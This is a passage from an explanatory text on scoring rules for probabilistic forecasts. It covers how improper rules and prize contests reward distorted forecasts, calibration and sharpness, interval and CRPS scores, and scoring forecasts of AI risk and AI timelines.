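A proper score also does not make anyone answer a question. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that people who want a good average Brier score should avoid uncertain questions. For example, a forecaster whose average is 0.09 should answer only questions where the probability is below 10% or above 90%, even if they know the exact probability for all the others. Any forecast between 30% and 70% will make their average worse whatever happens. Forecasters who want to protect their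 averages would therefore often skip the questions where forecasts are most needed.

Comparing forecasters with the crowd does not solve this. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and one forecaster knows it will not happen, a forecast of 0% beats the crowd by only a few thousandths of a point. According to Sempere and Lawsen, good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so this perfect forecast would lower their average advantage. Many questions about AI catastrophe have crowd forecasts this low.

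Some sites add up scores rather than averaging them, which tempts forecasters to do the opposite and answer every question by copying the crowd. One of the two researchers, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months this way. Metaculus has since replaced that points system, and it now hides the crowd's forecast for the first part of many tournament questions. Sempere and Lawsen suggest either requiring forecasters to answer every question or scoring each skipped question as if the forecaster had given the crowd's median.

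Forecasters competing for a prize also have a reason to keep their evidence to themselves. The organisers of a $50,000 Metaculus tournament on AI progress had to require at least three comments from each participant, and a top-ten forecaster admitted commenting less because sharing helped rivals.

### Improper rules in use

People who run forecasting contests often start with a proper scoring rule and then adjust it for a sensible reason, such as to give credit for near misses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did this with the multibin log score in FluSight, its influenza forecasting contests. Teams gave a probability for each week in which the flu season might peak, and their score was the logarithm of the total probability they had put on the correct week and the weeks on either side of it.

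Bracher (2021) explains in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* why this score is improper. A forecaster who thinks weeks 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely has an expected score of −0.27 if they report that belief. If they instead claim to be certain of week 4, they get a perfect 0 in any of the three cases. The distortion can even change which week is reported as most likely. In another of Bracher's examples, a forecaster who believes week 2 has a 60% chance gets the best expected score by putting about 91% on week 3 and nothing on week 2.

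Bracher then distorted forecasts that a strong team from Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in the 2016/17 season. The average score improved on all seven quantities the team had forecast. For flu activity one week ahead, it rose from −0.30 to −0.19. Yet the distorted forecasts were full of spikes and gaps and would have been little use to health officials. Bracher calls this hedging, a term statisticians use for any misreport that improves the score, although these forecasts were bolder than the team's beliefs. He strongly doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose. But teams commonly tune their models to the contest's score, and this tuning could introduce the distortion without anyone noticing.

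Sempere and Lawsen found a less obvious fault in the rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and CSET-Foretell, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran. Both sites averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open, so a question that resolved early was scored on fewer days. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question will resolve "no" after a year. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens but only 2 weeks out of 52 if it doesn't, in which case a bad forecast in that period has little effect on the score. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by saying 74% for the first two weeks and 0% after that.

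The distortion gets worse as the early period gets shorter. If there is a 1% chance that something happens on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance later, the best report for that day is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, apparently because they entered 1% as 1 instead of 0.01.) They show that the consensus on one real question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office started suspiciously high. They do not think the forecasters did this consciously, and one question is weak evidence that they did it at all.

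Questions about AI catastrophe usually have this problem, because a question about whether something will happen "before 2100" can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline. The remedy is to set the weight of each day in advance. On Metaculus, if a question resolves early, the remaining days until its scheduled close count as scores of zero in the average. Metaculus explains that without this rule, people could game a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. The disadvantage is that someone who correctly predicts an early "yes" gets a small score.

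Superforecasters earned their reputation in a tournament whose scoring rule had this fault, which affects how far to trust them. The company Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem at the time, but other participants voted not to correct it. Sempere and Lawsen estimate that exploiting the rule might have improved a team's scores by 10% to 20%. The superforecasters' median forecast was reportedly 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team's, so that gain is too small to explain their success. The platform superforecasters now use at the company has a proper rule.

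Even comparing a forecaster's score with the score of a base-rate forecast can make the result improper. Weather researchers often use a "skill score", which measures how much of the gap between the base-rate forecast's score and a perfect score the forecaster has closed. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying rule is proper, though for the Brier version the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

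### Contests with one winner

When a contest gives its prize to the person with the best total, forecasters care about their chance of finishing first, and improving their expected score is only one way to raise it. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament in the mathematics department at York. MacKay was leading with a few games to go and, so that he could not lose, switched to much more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. They turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along.

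People who are behind have the opposite incentive. Ordinary forecasts will leave them behind, so extreme ones give them a better chance of catching up. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfectly informed forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions. Honest forecasts put the forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two of the five raised that to 17.3%. With about ten questions, the incentive to distort any one of them was much weaker.

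Making a contest longer does not always make everyone honest, although many organisers assumed from results like the one above that a long enough contest would. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves this using a model in which each event has either a 10% or a 90% chance of happening. One contestant knows which, and the others know nothing and believe 50% every time. With any number of events from 32 upwards, if everybody else is roughly honest, the informed contestant has a better chance of winning by reporting 70% whenever they believe 90%, and 30% whenever they believe 10%.

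If the other contestants answer 50% on every event, their average Brier score is 0.25. A contestant who reports 90% or 10% scores 0.01 on each event that goes the expected way and 0.81 on each upset, so they win if fewer than 30% of events are upsets. If they report 70% or 30% instead, they score 0.09 and 0.49, and they win if fewer than 40% are upsets. When each event has a 10% chance of being an upset, this hedging worsens their expected score from 0.09 to 0.13, but it protects them against a run of bad luck.

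The gain from hedging is tiny, though. With 32 events, an honest contestant in this example would lose about once in 1,200 contests, and a hedging one about once in 180,000. A real forecaster might not bother to hedge, or might not notice the option. Leaders are also rarely this far ahead. Monroe and colleagues show that two contestants will be approximately honest if they are evenly matched and unsure enough about each other's forecasts. With several good forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others, so Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to be more common than hedging, and they cite winners of real contests who admitted to exaggerating.

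They also conjecture that a long contest will still usually pick out the best forecaster. If so, these contests are a reasonable way to find good forecasters, but they don't reliably collect the probabilities that anyone assessing the chance of an AI catastrophe needs.

Organisers can reduce the problem by collecting all the forecasts in advance, as MacKay recommends, or by revealing less on the leaderboard during the contest. They can also award the prize by lottery and give more tickets to better scores, so that every improvement in a score raises the chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues (2021) designed contests in which honesty is the best strategy, but organisers rarely use such designs. Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score, and calls this "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. But squaring favours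 gambles, because doubling a score quadruples the prize. Questions about AI are often far from independent, since one breakthrough can decide many of them. Metaculus gives less weight to questions it finds highly correlated.

Reputation can work like a prize for first place. Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the top 2% of its public site, and MacKay's warning that cash bonuses for passing a threshold encourage misreporting applies to that title too. Forecasters may also care less about their scores on questions that take years to resolve. One leading CSET-Foretell forecaster commented that a "yes" on an antitrust question would earn a lot of points, but a "no" could come only in about five years, when they probably would not care about their score.

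### Small probabilities

The Brier and log scores both reward honesty, so the choice between them depends on which errors should be penalized most. In forecasts of AI risk, the important differences are often between small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, which is ten times too low. This error adds (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 to the expected Brier score, as much as saying 49.1% when the true chance is 50%. It adds about 0.014 nats to the expected log loss, about as much as saying 42% when the true chance is 50%.

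MacKay explains the difference by how steeply the expected loss rises as a forecast moves away from the true probability p. The curvature of the expected loss at p is always 2 for the Brier score. For the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%. A small error of the same number of percentage points therefore raises the expected log loss about 25 times as much near 1% as near 50%. Metaculus gives this sensitivity as its reason for using log scores, because forecasting unlikely but consequential events is one of its main goals. Karger and colleagues recommended log scores for tournaments on existential risk for a similar reason.

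The Brier and log scores can disagree about who is the better forecaster. For example, if a type of accident happens 1% of the time, one forecaster might always say 0.1%, ten times too low, and another 3%, three times too high. Both rules give the best expected score to a forecast of 1%. The Brier score favours the first forecaster, whose expected loss exceeds that of the 1% forecast by 0.000081, against 0.0004 for the second. The log score favours the second, whose extra loss is about 0.009 nats against 0.014. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements can persist however much data there is. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared a wide variety of strictly proper rules on forecasts of world events and found that conclusions varied greatly. For forecasts of danger, it makes sense to choose the rule before seeing the scores.

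Even with a more sensitive rule, it takes many outcomes to distinguish between forecasts of small probabilities. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If 3% were right, forecasting 0.38% instead would worsen the expected score by only 0.0007 under the Brier score and 0.036 nats under the log score. Differences in total log score translate directly into odds, and on average it would take about 80 independent questions with this same pair of forecasts for the results to favour 3% by 20 to 1.

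### A wrong 0%

The log score gives its worst penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no later success can repair the forecaster's average. The Brier penalty for the same mistake is 1, and three perfect forecasts would bring the forecaster level with someone who said 50% on all four questions.

Karger and colleagues regard the infinite penalty as an advantage. They most want forecasters to avoid declaring an existential risk impossible, and under the Brier score a forecaster can make that mistake and recover. MacKay compares a forecaster who wrongly rules out an event to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and can't keep playing. Statisticians call the advice against assigning a probability of zero Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army to "think it possible you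 may be mistaken". Assigning exactly zero also implies that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, which is hard to defend for anything to do with AI in 2100.

However, the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens causes problems when scores are averaged. A forecaster who makes this mistake through one typo in a thousand answers ends up with the same average as one who makes it every week, and neither has any reason to be careful after that. The penalty also does little to discourage a forecast of 0% for human extinction, since nobody would be left to apply it if the forecast were wrong.

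Sites that use log scores therefore limit the penalty, which is unnecessary with the Brier score. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. On a scale where always saying 50% earns 0, the worst possible score is −897 and the best is +99.9, so one worst score cancels out about nine of the best. Another method is to accept any probability but calculate the score as if the forecaster had given the actual outcome at least a 0.1% chance. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that this makes the rule improper. Someone who believes the probability is 0.05% should report 0%, because the penalty if the event happens is the same and the score if it doesn't is slightly better.

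Limiting the permitted answers avoids this perverse incentive, but it also prevents some people from saying what they believe. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030. The lowest probability Metaculus accepts is 0.1%, a thousand times higher. The software behind Good Judgment Open accepted only whole percentages when Sempere and Lawsen examined it, so the same forecasters would have had to choose between 0% and 1%.

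## Calibration, sharpness and interval forecasts

In a city where it rains on half of all days, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every morning will be right about how often it rains, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Statisticians would call this forecaster calibrated but not sharp.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events that a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is. A probability is sharper the closer it is to 0% or 100%, and a range is sharper the narrower it is. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so anyone can measure it immediately, but measuring calibration requires the outcomes of many forecasts.

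Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate the difference between calibration and sharpness with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster always gives the base rate, another knows the pattern, and a third knows the pattern but forecasts it with too little confidence.

| Forecaster | Rainy days | Dry days | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the base rate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
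| Knows the pattern | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the pattern, but timid | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are useless. The timid forecaster is badly calibrated, because it always rains when they say 75%, but anyone who noticed this could still use the forecasts to plan their week.

Forecasters can be both confident and badly calibrated. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote Philip Tetlock's summary of ten-year forecasts from 1985 to 2005. "Boomsters" gave probabilities of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and "doomsters" gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. If every forecast had been exactly 65% or 70%, the two groups' Brier scores would have been about 0.38 and 0.44. Forecasting 50% every time would have given a better score of 0.25.

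### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. To see how much each contributes, group a forecaster's N answers by the probability they stated. Let f be the probability stated in a group, n the number of forecasts in it, g the fraction of those events that happened, and b the fraction that happened across all groups. Then

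Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where

- reliability = the sum over groups of (n/N)(f − g)²
- resolution = the sum over groups of (n/N)(g − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better, despite its name. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies differ from the overall base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is largest when half of the events happen.

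A forecaster can be worse calibrated than another and still have a better Brier score. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. Someone who says 30% every time has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0, so their Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A second forecaster says 60% for 50 of the events, of which 25 happen, and 10% for the other 50, of which five happen. The events they gave 60% happened 50% of the time, so their reliability is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. The frequencies in the two groups, 50% and 10%, are each 20 percentage points from the base rate, so their resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Their Brier score is 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.175, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.21.

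Foster and Hart combine uncertainty and resolution into a single "refinement" score, which they regard as the part of the Brier score that shows expertise, because other people can repair poor calibration. If a forecaster's 70% predictions come true 40% of the time, a reader can treat "70%" as meaning 40%. Foster and Hart prove that this also works without hindsight. Replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number will, in the long run, remove the calibration error from the Brier score. Relabelling forecasts cannot repair a lack of refinement, because it does not separate events that the forecaster gave the same number.

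Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that the score under any proper scoring rule can be split into calibration and refinement, as the Brier score can. They also argue that calibration is useful in its own right, because someone who takes the best action according to calibrated forecasts will not, in the long run, regret having trusted them, whatever is at stake in the decisions. But refinement depends on the rule, so one of two perfectly calibrated forecasters can match or beat the other on the Brier score and lose under another proper rule.

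Separating calibration error from the rest of the Brier score requires multiple forecasts at the same probability. If someone never uses the same number twice, each group contains one event, and the observed frequency in that group is either 0% or 100%. The whole Brier score then counts as calibration error, however good the forecasts were. People therefore group forecasts into ranges such as 60–70%, which helps if there are enough forecasts.

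### As sharp as calibration allows

For forecasts of quantities, such as a wind speed or a benchmark score, a forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of outcomes land inside their 80% ranges, and likewise at other levels. A common check is to record where each outcome fell in the forecaster's distribution. If the forecaster is calibrated, outcomes fall equally often in each tenth of the distribution, measured by probability. The distributions were too wide if too many outcomes fall near the middle, and too narrow if too many fall at the two ends.

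Passing this check is not enough. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 outcomes, each a known signal plus random noise, and compared four forecasters. The ideal forecaster used the signal correctly. The climatological one ignored it and always gave the long-run distribution, which is like stating the base rate. The "unfocused" one put half of its probability in the right place and half one unit too high or too low. The fourth, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigned each forecast at random to one of three students, one who forecast too high, one too low and one with too much uncertainty. The last column shows a proper score for whole distributions, explained below, and lower is better.

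| Forecaster | Outcomes inside 90% ranges | Average width of 90% ranges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

Calibration barely distinguishes the four forecasters, but ranking them by the width of their ranges puts them in the right order. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means that among forecasters whose ranges contain the truth as often as they should, the one with the narrowest ranges is best.

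The idea that the sharpest calibrated forecast is ideal is a conjecture, and it fails for weak versions of calibration. Suppose someone predicts heads with 100% and 0% probability on alternate tosses of a fair coin. Their average forecast is 50%, which matches the frequency of heads, but their forecasts are worthless despite being much sharper than a constant 50%. The principle only works if the calibration check is strict enough to detect that half of the tosses given a 100% chance of heads landed tails.

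### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A forecaster can improve their calibration record without getting better at forecasting. Suppose they have said 70% about 30 events and only 18 happened. If they now say 70% about ten events that are practically certain, 28 of the 40 will have happened, which is 70%. The Brier score discourages this trick, since each forecast of 70% for a certainty incurs a penalty of 0.09.

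Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can choose forecasts that will end up calibrated whatever the weather does. The forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random. Otherwise an opponent who controlled the weather and knew the forecaster's method could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry on all other days.

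The proof treats forecasting as a game against this opponent, who knows the past and the forecaster's method but not the next random draw. If the opponent had to reveal their strategy, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest permitted value, and be calibrated apart from the rounding. The minimax theorem, which applies to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that a forecaster who may randomise can do just as well without seeing the opponent's strategy.

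This takes a long time. The version of the proof in Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey requires far more forecasts than the cube of the number of steps on the probability scale. With steps of ten percentage points, that means far more than 1,000 forecasts. Most people who forecast AI risk have far fewer resolved questions than that, so in practice easy questions are a bigger threat to their calibration statistics than random numbers.

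A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass stricter calibration tests too. An examiner could check even-numbered days separately, or days that follow rain, and this would expose someone who says 50% every day in a place with a simple pattern. But according to the survey, a forecaster who randomises can satisfy any list of such checks. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved a general version for any test that ends after a finite number of forecasts and rarely fails someone who knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows how the test works, but nothing about the events, can choose forecasts at random in a way that will very probably pass. The calculations may be impractical, though. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra found a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving a factoring problem that computer scientists believe to be very hard.

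### Falsifiable theories from people who know nothing

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that observations could prove it wrong. In *Falsifiability* (2008; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011), Olszewski and Sandroni ask whether this requirement would keep out people who know nothing. In their model, a theory gives probabilities for the next outcome after any possible history. It is falsifiable if, after every history, it assigns zero probability to some further sequence of events. A tester offers an expert a small reward for a falsifiable theory, with a large penalty if events ever contradict it.

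Most of the assumptions work against an ignorant Bob. Alice collects data and keeps testing forever. Bob cannot revise his theory once he has announced it, cares as much about a penalty in the distant future as about one tomorrow, and judges every plan by the worst data that could appear. Alice can make the penalty as large as she likes. Two assumptions help Bob, which are that Alice has no prior beliefs about which theories are plausible and that he may choose his theory at random.

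Bob only needs to randomise. If Alice asks him to name a colour that cannot come out of an urn with 100 possible colours, he can pick one at random and have only a 1% chance of being wrong, whatever is in the urn. For a long series of coin tosses, he could pick a random sequence of 20 heads and tails and say that the first 20 tosses will not match it, then do the same with a sequence of 21 for the next 21 tosses, 22 after that, and so on for ever. Future tosses could always refute him, but the chance that they ever will is less than one in 500,000. Similarly, someone forecasting AI risk could declare it impossible that AI accidents will kill exactly 12,407 people in 2043, a precise and falsifiable claim that requires no knowledge of AI.

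Rewarding Bob when the data support his theory doesn't work either, but Olszewski and Sandroni find a penalty-based contract that only an informed Bob would accept. Under this contract, Bob pays a fine if something happens that is very unlikely according to his own theory, such as a long run of white swans followed by one of another colour. An informed Bob accepts because he thinks he is unlikely to be fined. An ignorant Bob turns the contract down, but only because he judges it by the worst case, so it might not deter a more optimistic charlatan.

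### Comparing rivals

These results all concern one forecaster tested alone. If one of two rival forecasters knows the probabilities, a tester can find out which. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives a simple test for this. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, the test reaches any desired precision in a fixed time and needs no prior knowledge of the events. The survey also describes a test that groups occasions by the combination of forecasts made and checks each forecaster's calibration within each group. For example, two forecasters cannot both be calibrated across the days when one says 70% and the other says 30%. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and colleagues, 2019) designs a contract for several experts that needs only a single outcome, because none of them can be sure how much the others know.

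Proper scores are also useful for comparing forecasters. A reader can learn little from one forecaster's Brier score of 0.2 without knowing how hard the questions were, but the difficulty matters much less if a rival scored 0.15 on the same questions.

A test that compares forecasters can also be gamed, because a forecaster who knows a rival's method in advance can treat it as part of the test. More seriously for AI risk, Olszewski and Sandroni showed in separate work that if none of the forecasters is informed, they can independently produce false forecasts that pass as knowledge. Nobody may well know the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If so, a comparison between experts and superforecasters could show who was less wrong, but not that the winner's probabilities were right.

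Stewart shows that a tester can usually tell experts from charlatans if the tester has prior beliefs about how the events arise and accepts a small chance of failing a true expert.

### The interval score

Someone who forecasts a benchmark result usually gives a range. A score based only on how often these ranges contain the result is easy to game. A forecaster who has to give 80% ranges for scores between 0 and 100 could answer [0, 100] four times out of five and, the fifth time, give a range that is sure to miss. Their ranges would contain the result exactly 80% of the time.

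The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. A central (1 − α) interval [l, u] leaves a probability of α/2 below l and α/2 above u. If the outcome is y, the score is

- u − l, if y is inside the interval
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y), if y is below it
- (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u), if y is above it

Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and 2/α is 10, so each point of width adds 1 to the score and each point by which the result falls outside the interval adds 10. Here are two 80% intervals for the same benchmark.

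| Interval | Result 40 | Result 50 | Result 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [25, 45] | 20 | 70 | 510 |
| [5, 95] | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The narrow interval scores much better if the result is 40. It also scores better at 50, even though only the wide interval contains that result, because the narrow interval misses by just five points. At 94, the narrow interval misses by 49 points and scores 20 + 490 = 510.

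The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Suppose a forecaster is considering raising the upper end of an 80% interval by one point. This adds 1 to the score but saves up to 10 if the result is above the original upper end, so it is worth doing as long as the chance of such a result is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so the best interval runs from the forecaster's 10th percentile to their 90th.

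A wider interval carries a larger width penalty, but it can still have the better expected score if the forecaster is really uncertain. Suppose the only plausible results are 40, if progress continues as usual, and 94, if there is a breakthrough. The narrow interval has the better expected score only if the chance of 40 is above about 86%. Someone who thinks a breakthrough has a 25% chance should therefore give the wide interval and accept its 90-point penalty. Someone who is privately sure that the result will be near 40, but gives the wide interval to be safe, should expect a penalty 70 points larger than necessary.

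### Several intervals and whole distributions

A single interval leaves out a lot. [25, 45] gets the same score for a result of 26 as for 44, and it doesn't show which the forecaster expected. The weighted interval score therefore combines the interval scores from K intervals with the error of the median m:

WIS = [½|y − m| + the sum over intervals of (α/2) × interval score] ÷ (K + ½)

If the forecaster with the narrow interval above gave a median of 35 and the other gave 50, their weighted scores would be about 3 and 9 for a result of 40, and about 54 and 21 for a result of 94. The forecasters rank in the same order as before, but the gaps between their scores are smaller, partly because the weight α/2 cancels the factor of 10 applied to misses.

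*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) sets out the weighted interval score for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States. Teams submitted a median and 11 prediction intervals at levels from 10% to 98%. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the score the "de facto standard" for judging epidemic forecasts.

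The score also splits into penalties for width, for forecasting too high and for forecasting too low. Bracher and colleagues used this to compare two models on one-week-ahead forecasts from the 2016/17 flu season. The models' intervals were about equally wide. Both models were too cautious about their 80% intervals, which contained 88% of the results for one model and all of them for the other, so the first looks better on coverage alone. But the first model had larger penalties for misses and a worse average score, 0.35 percentage points against 0.25.

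With many evenly spaced intervals, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which grades a whole distribution. Let F(y) be the forecast probability that the result is y or lower. If the actual result is x, the score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1(y ≥ x))² dy

where 1(y ≥ x) equals 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. For any given y, the squared term is just a Brier score for the question "will the result be y or lower?" The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It has the same units as the quantity itself, and for someone who gives a single number with complete confidence, it equals the size of their error.

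The CRPS and the weighted interval score reward forecasts for being close, which the log score does not. Bracher and colleagues imagine two forecasts of hospital beds, one centred on about 60 and a sharper one centred on about 80. If 190 beds are needed, the lower forecast gets the better log score, because its wider spread gave slightly more probability to exactly 190. The higher forecast gets the better weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3, where lower is better (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). A hospital would also have preferred the higher forecast, because planning for the worst 5% of cases would have meant 128 beds rather than 118.

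Bracher and colleagues suggest the log score where a single badly misguided forecast would be very harmful, which fits forecasts of AI catastrophe. For forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone, closeness to the true date matters more. A forecast that is two years early is more useful than one that is 20 years early, even if both gave the true year the same tiny probability.

### When will AI do X?

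Many AI forecasts estimate when an event will happen, though it may never happen. The natural format for these forecasts is a curve F(t), the probability that the event happens by year t. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave three points on such a curve for the event "Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists". The last was 74.8% by 2100, and the remaining 25.2% covers every later date and the possibility that it never happens.

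The interval score doesn't work when a forecaster gives a sizeable probability to the event never happening. The upper end of an 80% interval should be the year by which the event has a 90% chance of having happened. If the forecaster gives "never" more than a 10% chance, there is no such year, so the interval has no upper end and its width is infinite. Replacing "never" with a late date such as 2200 makes the score finite, but the width then depends mostly on the date chosen.

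The CRPS has a similar problem if it runs over all future years. Someone who gives "never" a 5% chance would lose 0.05² = 0.0025 for every year after the event, without end. The simplest remedy is to stop at a fixed year, such as 2100. The organiser asks for the probability that the event will have happened by the end of each year up to then, and adds up the Brier scores. "In 2150" and "never" then count as the same answer, and forecasters can give them any probability without risking an unlimited penalty.

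Adding up yearly Brier scores also lets evaluators score part of a forecast early. If AI has not done X by the end of 2028, the probability given for that date can be scored, even though no one yet knows when, if ever, AI will do X. The table shows two forecasters' probabilities for four dates over the next few years, with their total Brier scores.

| Forecaster | By 2027 | By 2028 | By 2029 | By 2030 | Total if X happens in 2029 | Total if X has not happened by the end of 2030 |
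|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects it soon | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Expects it later | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 1.38 | 0.08 |

At the end of 2028, with X still not done, the totals so far would be 0.20 and about 0.01. This large lead is weak evidence, because the forecaster who expects X soon gave a 60% chance that it would not have happened by then, and so could be exactly right and still be behind. The yearly questions are also all about one event, so four of them provide much less evidence than four unrelated questions would. Checking whether someone's date forecasts are calibrated requires forecasts of many different milestones.

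Early scoring must also count only the dates that have passed. If X happens in 2029 and the organiser immediately scores "by 2050" as a "yes", forecasters have the same reason to exaggerate as on any question that can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the deadline. Waiting until 2050 to score that answer removes the incentive but leaves the later part of the curve untested for decades. Two people whose forecasts match up to 2030 will have identical scores in 2030, even if they disagree completely about 2100.

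### What audiences want from a range

Forecasters also have to satisfy readers, who may not reward wide intervals the way a proper score does. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster showed people pairs of estimates along with the correct answer and asked which estimate was better. One pair concerned the number of countries in the United Nations, which was then 159. Most people preferred "140 to 150" to "50 to 300", although only the wider range contained the answer. Yaniv and Foster concluded that people trade accuracy against informativeness, and will accept a small error in return for a much narrower range.

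Readers may be right to prefer the narrow range. If both ranges were 80% intervals, the narrow one would have the better interval score, 100 against 250. If both were 95% intervals, each unit of error would add 40 points instead of 10, and the narrow range would have the worse score, 370 against 250. Whether the narrow range is better therefore depends on the confidence level the forecaster claimed, which public forecasts of AI progress often omit.

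People who are being scored seem to have different intuitions. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes testing an online programme that teaches people to make better-calibrated predictions. Users were confused when they earned no points for a range that contained the answer, and they tended to expect about zero when the answer fell just outside. The interval score works differently. In the benchmark example, the wide interval contained the result of 50 and still did worse than the narrow one that missed it. Greenberg was willing to give up propriety in some cases to make scores easier to understand, which may be sensible for training. Doing so is riskier when the ranges will inform a decision, because forecasters who get credit for every hit have a reason to make their ranges wider than their beliefs justify, while those trying to impress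 an audience have a reason to make them too narrow.

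## Giving a range of probabilities instead of one number

A forecaster who expects an AI milestone "between 2030 and 2045" has given a range for the year. The actual year will fall inside or outside that range, so an interval score can grade the forecast. A forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 "between 5% and 50%" has given a range of probabilities for a single event, which philosophers and statisticians call an imprecise probability. An interval score cannot grade this forecast, because the catastrophe will either happen or not, and neither outcome reveals a probability to compare with the range.

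A forecaster who gives a range of 5% to 50% for a catastrophe may be honestly reporting thin evidence, or may be trying to avoid blame. They can cite the 50% if the catastrophe happens and the 5% if it doesn't. Readers can't tell from the forecast alone which motive the forecaster had. A scoring rule could help if it led forecasters to report ranges that match their real uncertainty.

### The argument from thin evidence

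The case for ranges starts from the claim that evidence sometimes doesn't justify a single number. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) gives the example of an urn with ten balls. Someone saw three red balls go in but doesn't know the colours of the other seven. The chance of drawing a red ball is at least 30%, but the evidence doesn't favour any figure between 30% and 100%. To give one number, the observer has to assume something about the other seven balls. Assuming that each is as likely to be red as not gives 65%, for example, but nothing the observer saw supports that assumption.

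A single number can overstate what a person knows. Suppose two people both say that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but one has tossed it scores of times and the other has never seen it. If the second person instead said "between 0% and 100%", readers could see the difference in their evidence. The philosopher Jim Joyce treats the width of a range as a rough gauge of how specific the evidence is. The statistician Peter Walley gives other reasons for using ranges, such as conflicting expert testimony. For example, someone who trusted both groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament equally might put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.38% and 3%, the two groups' medians.

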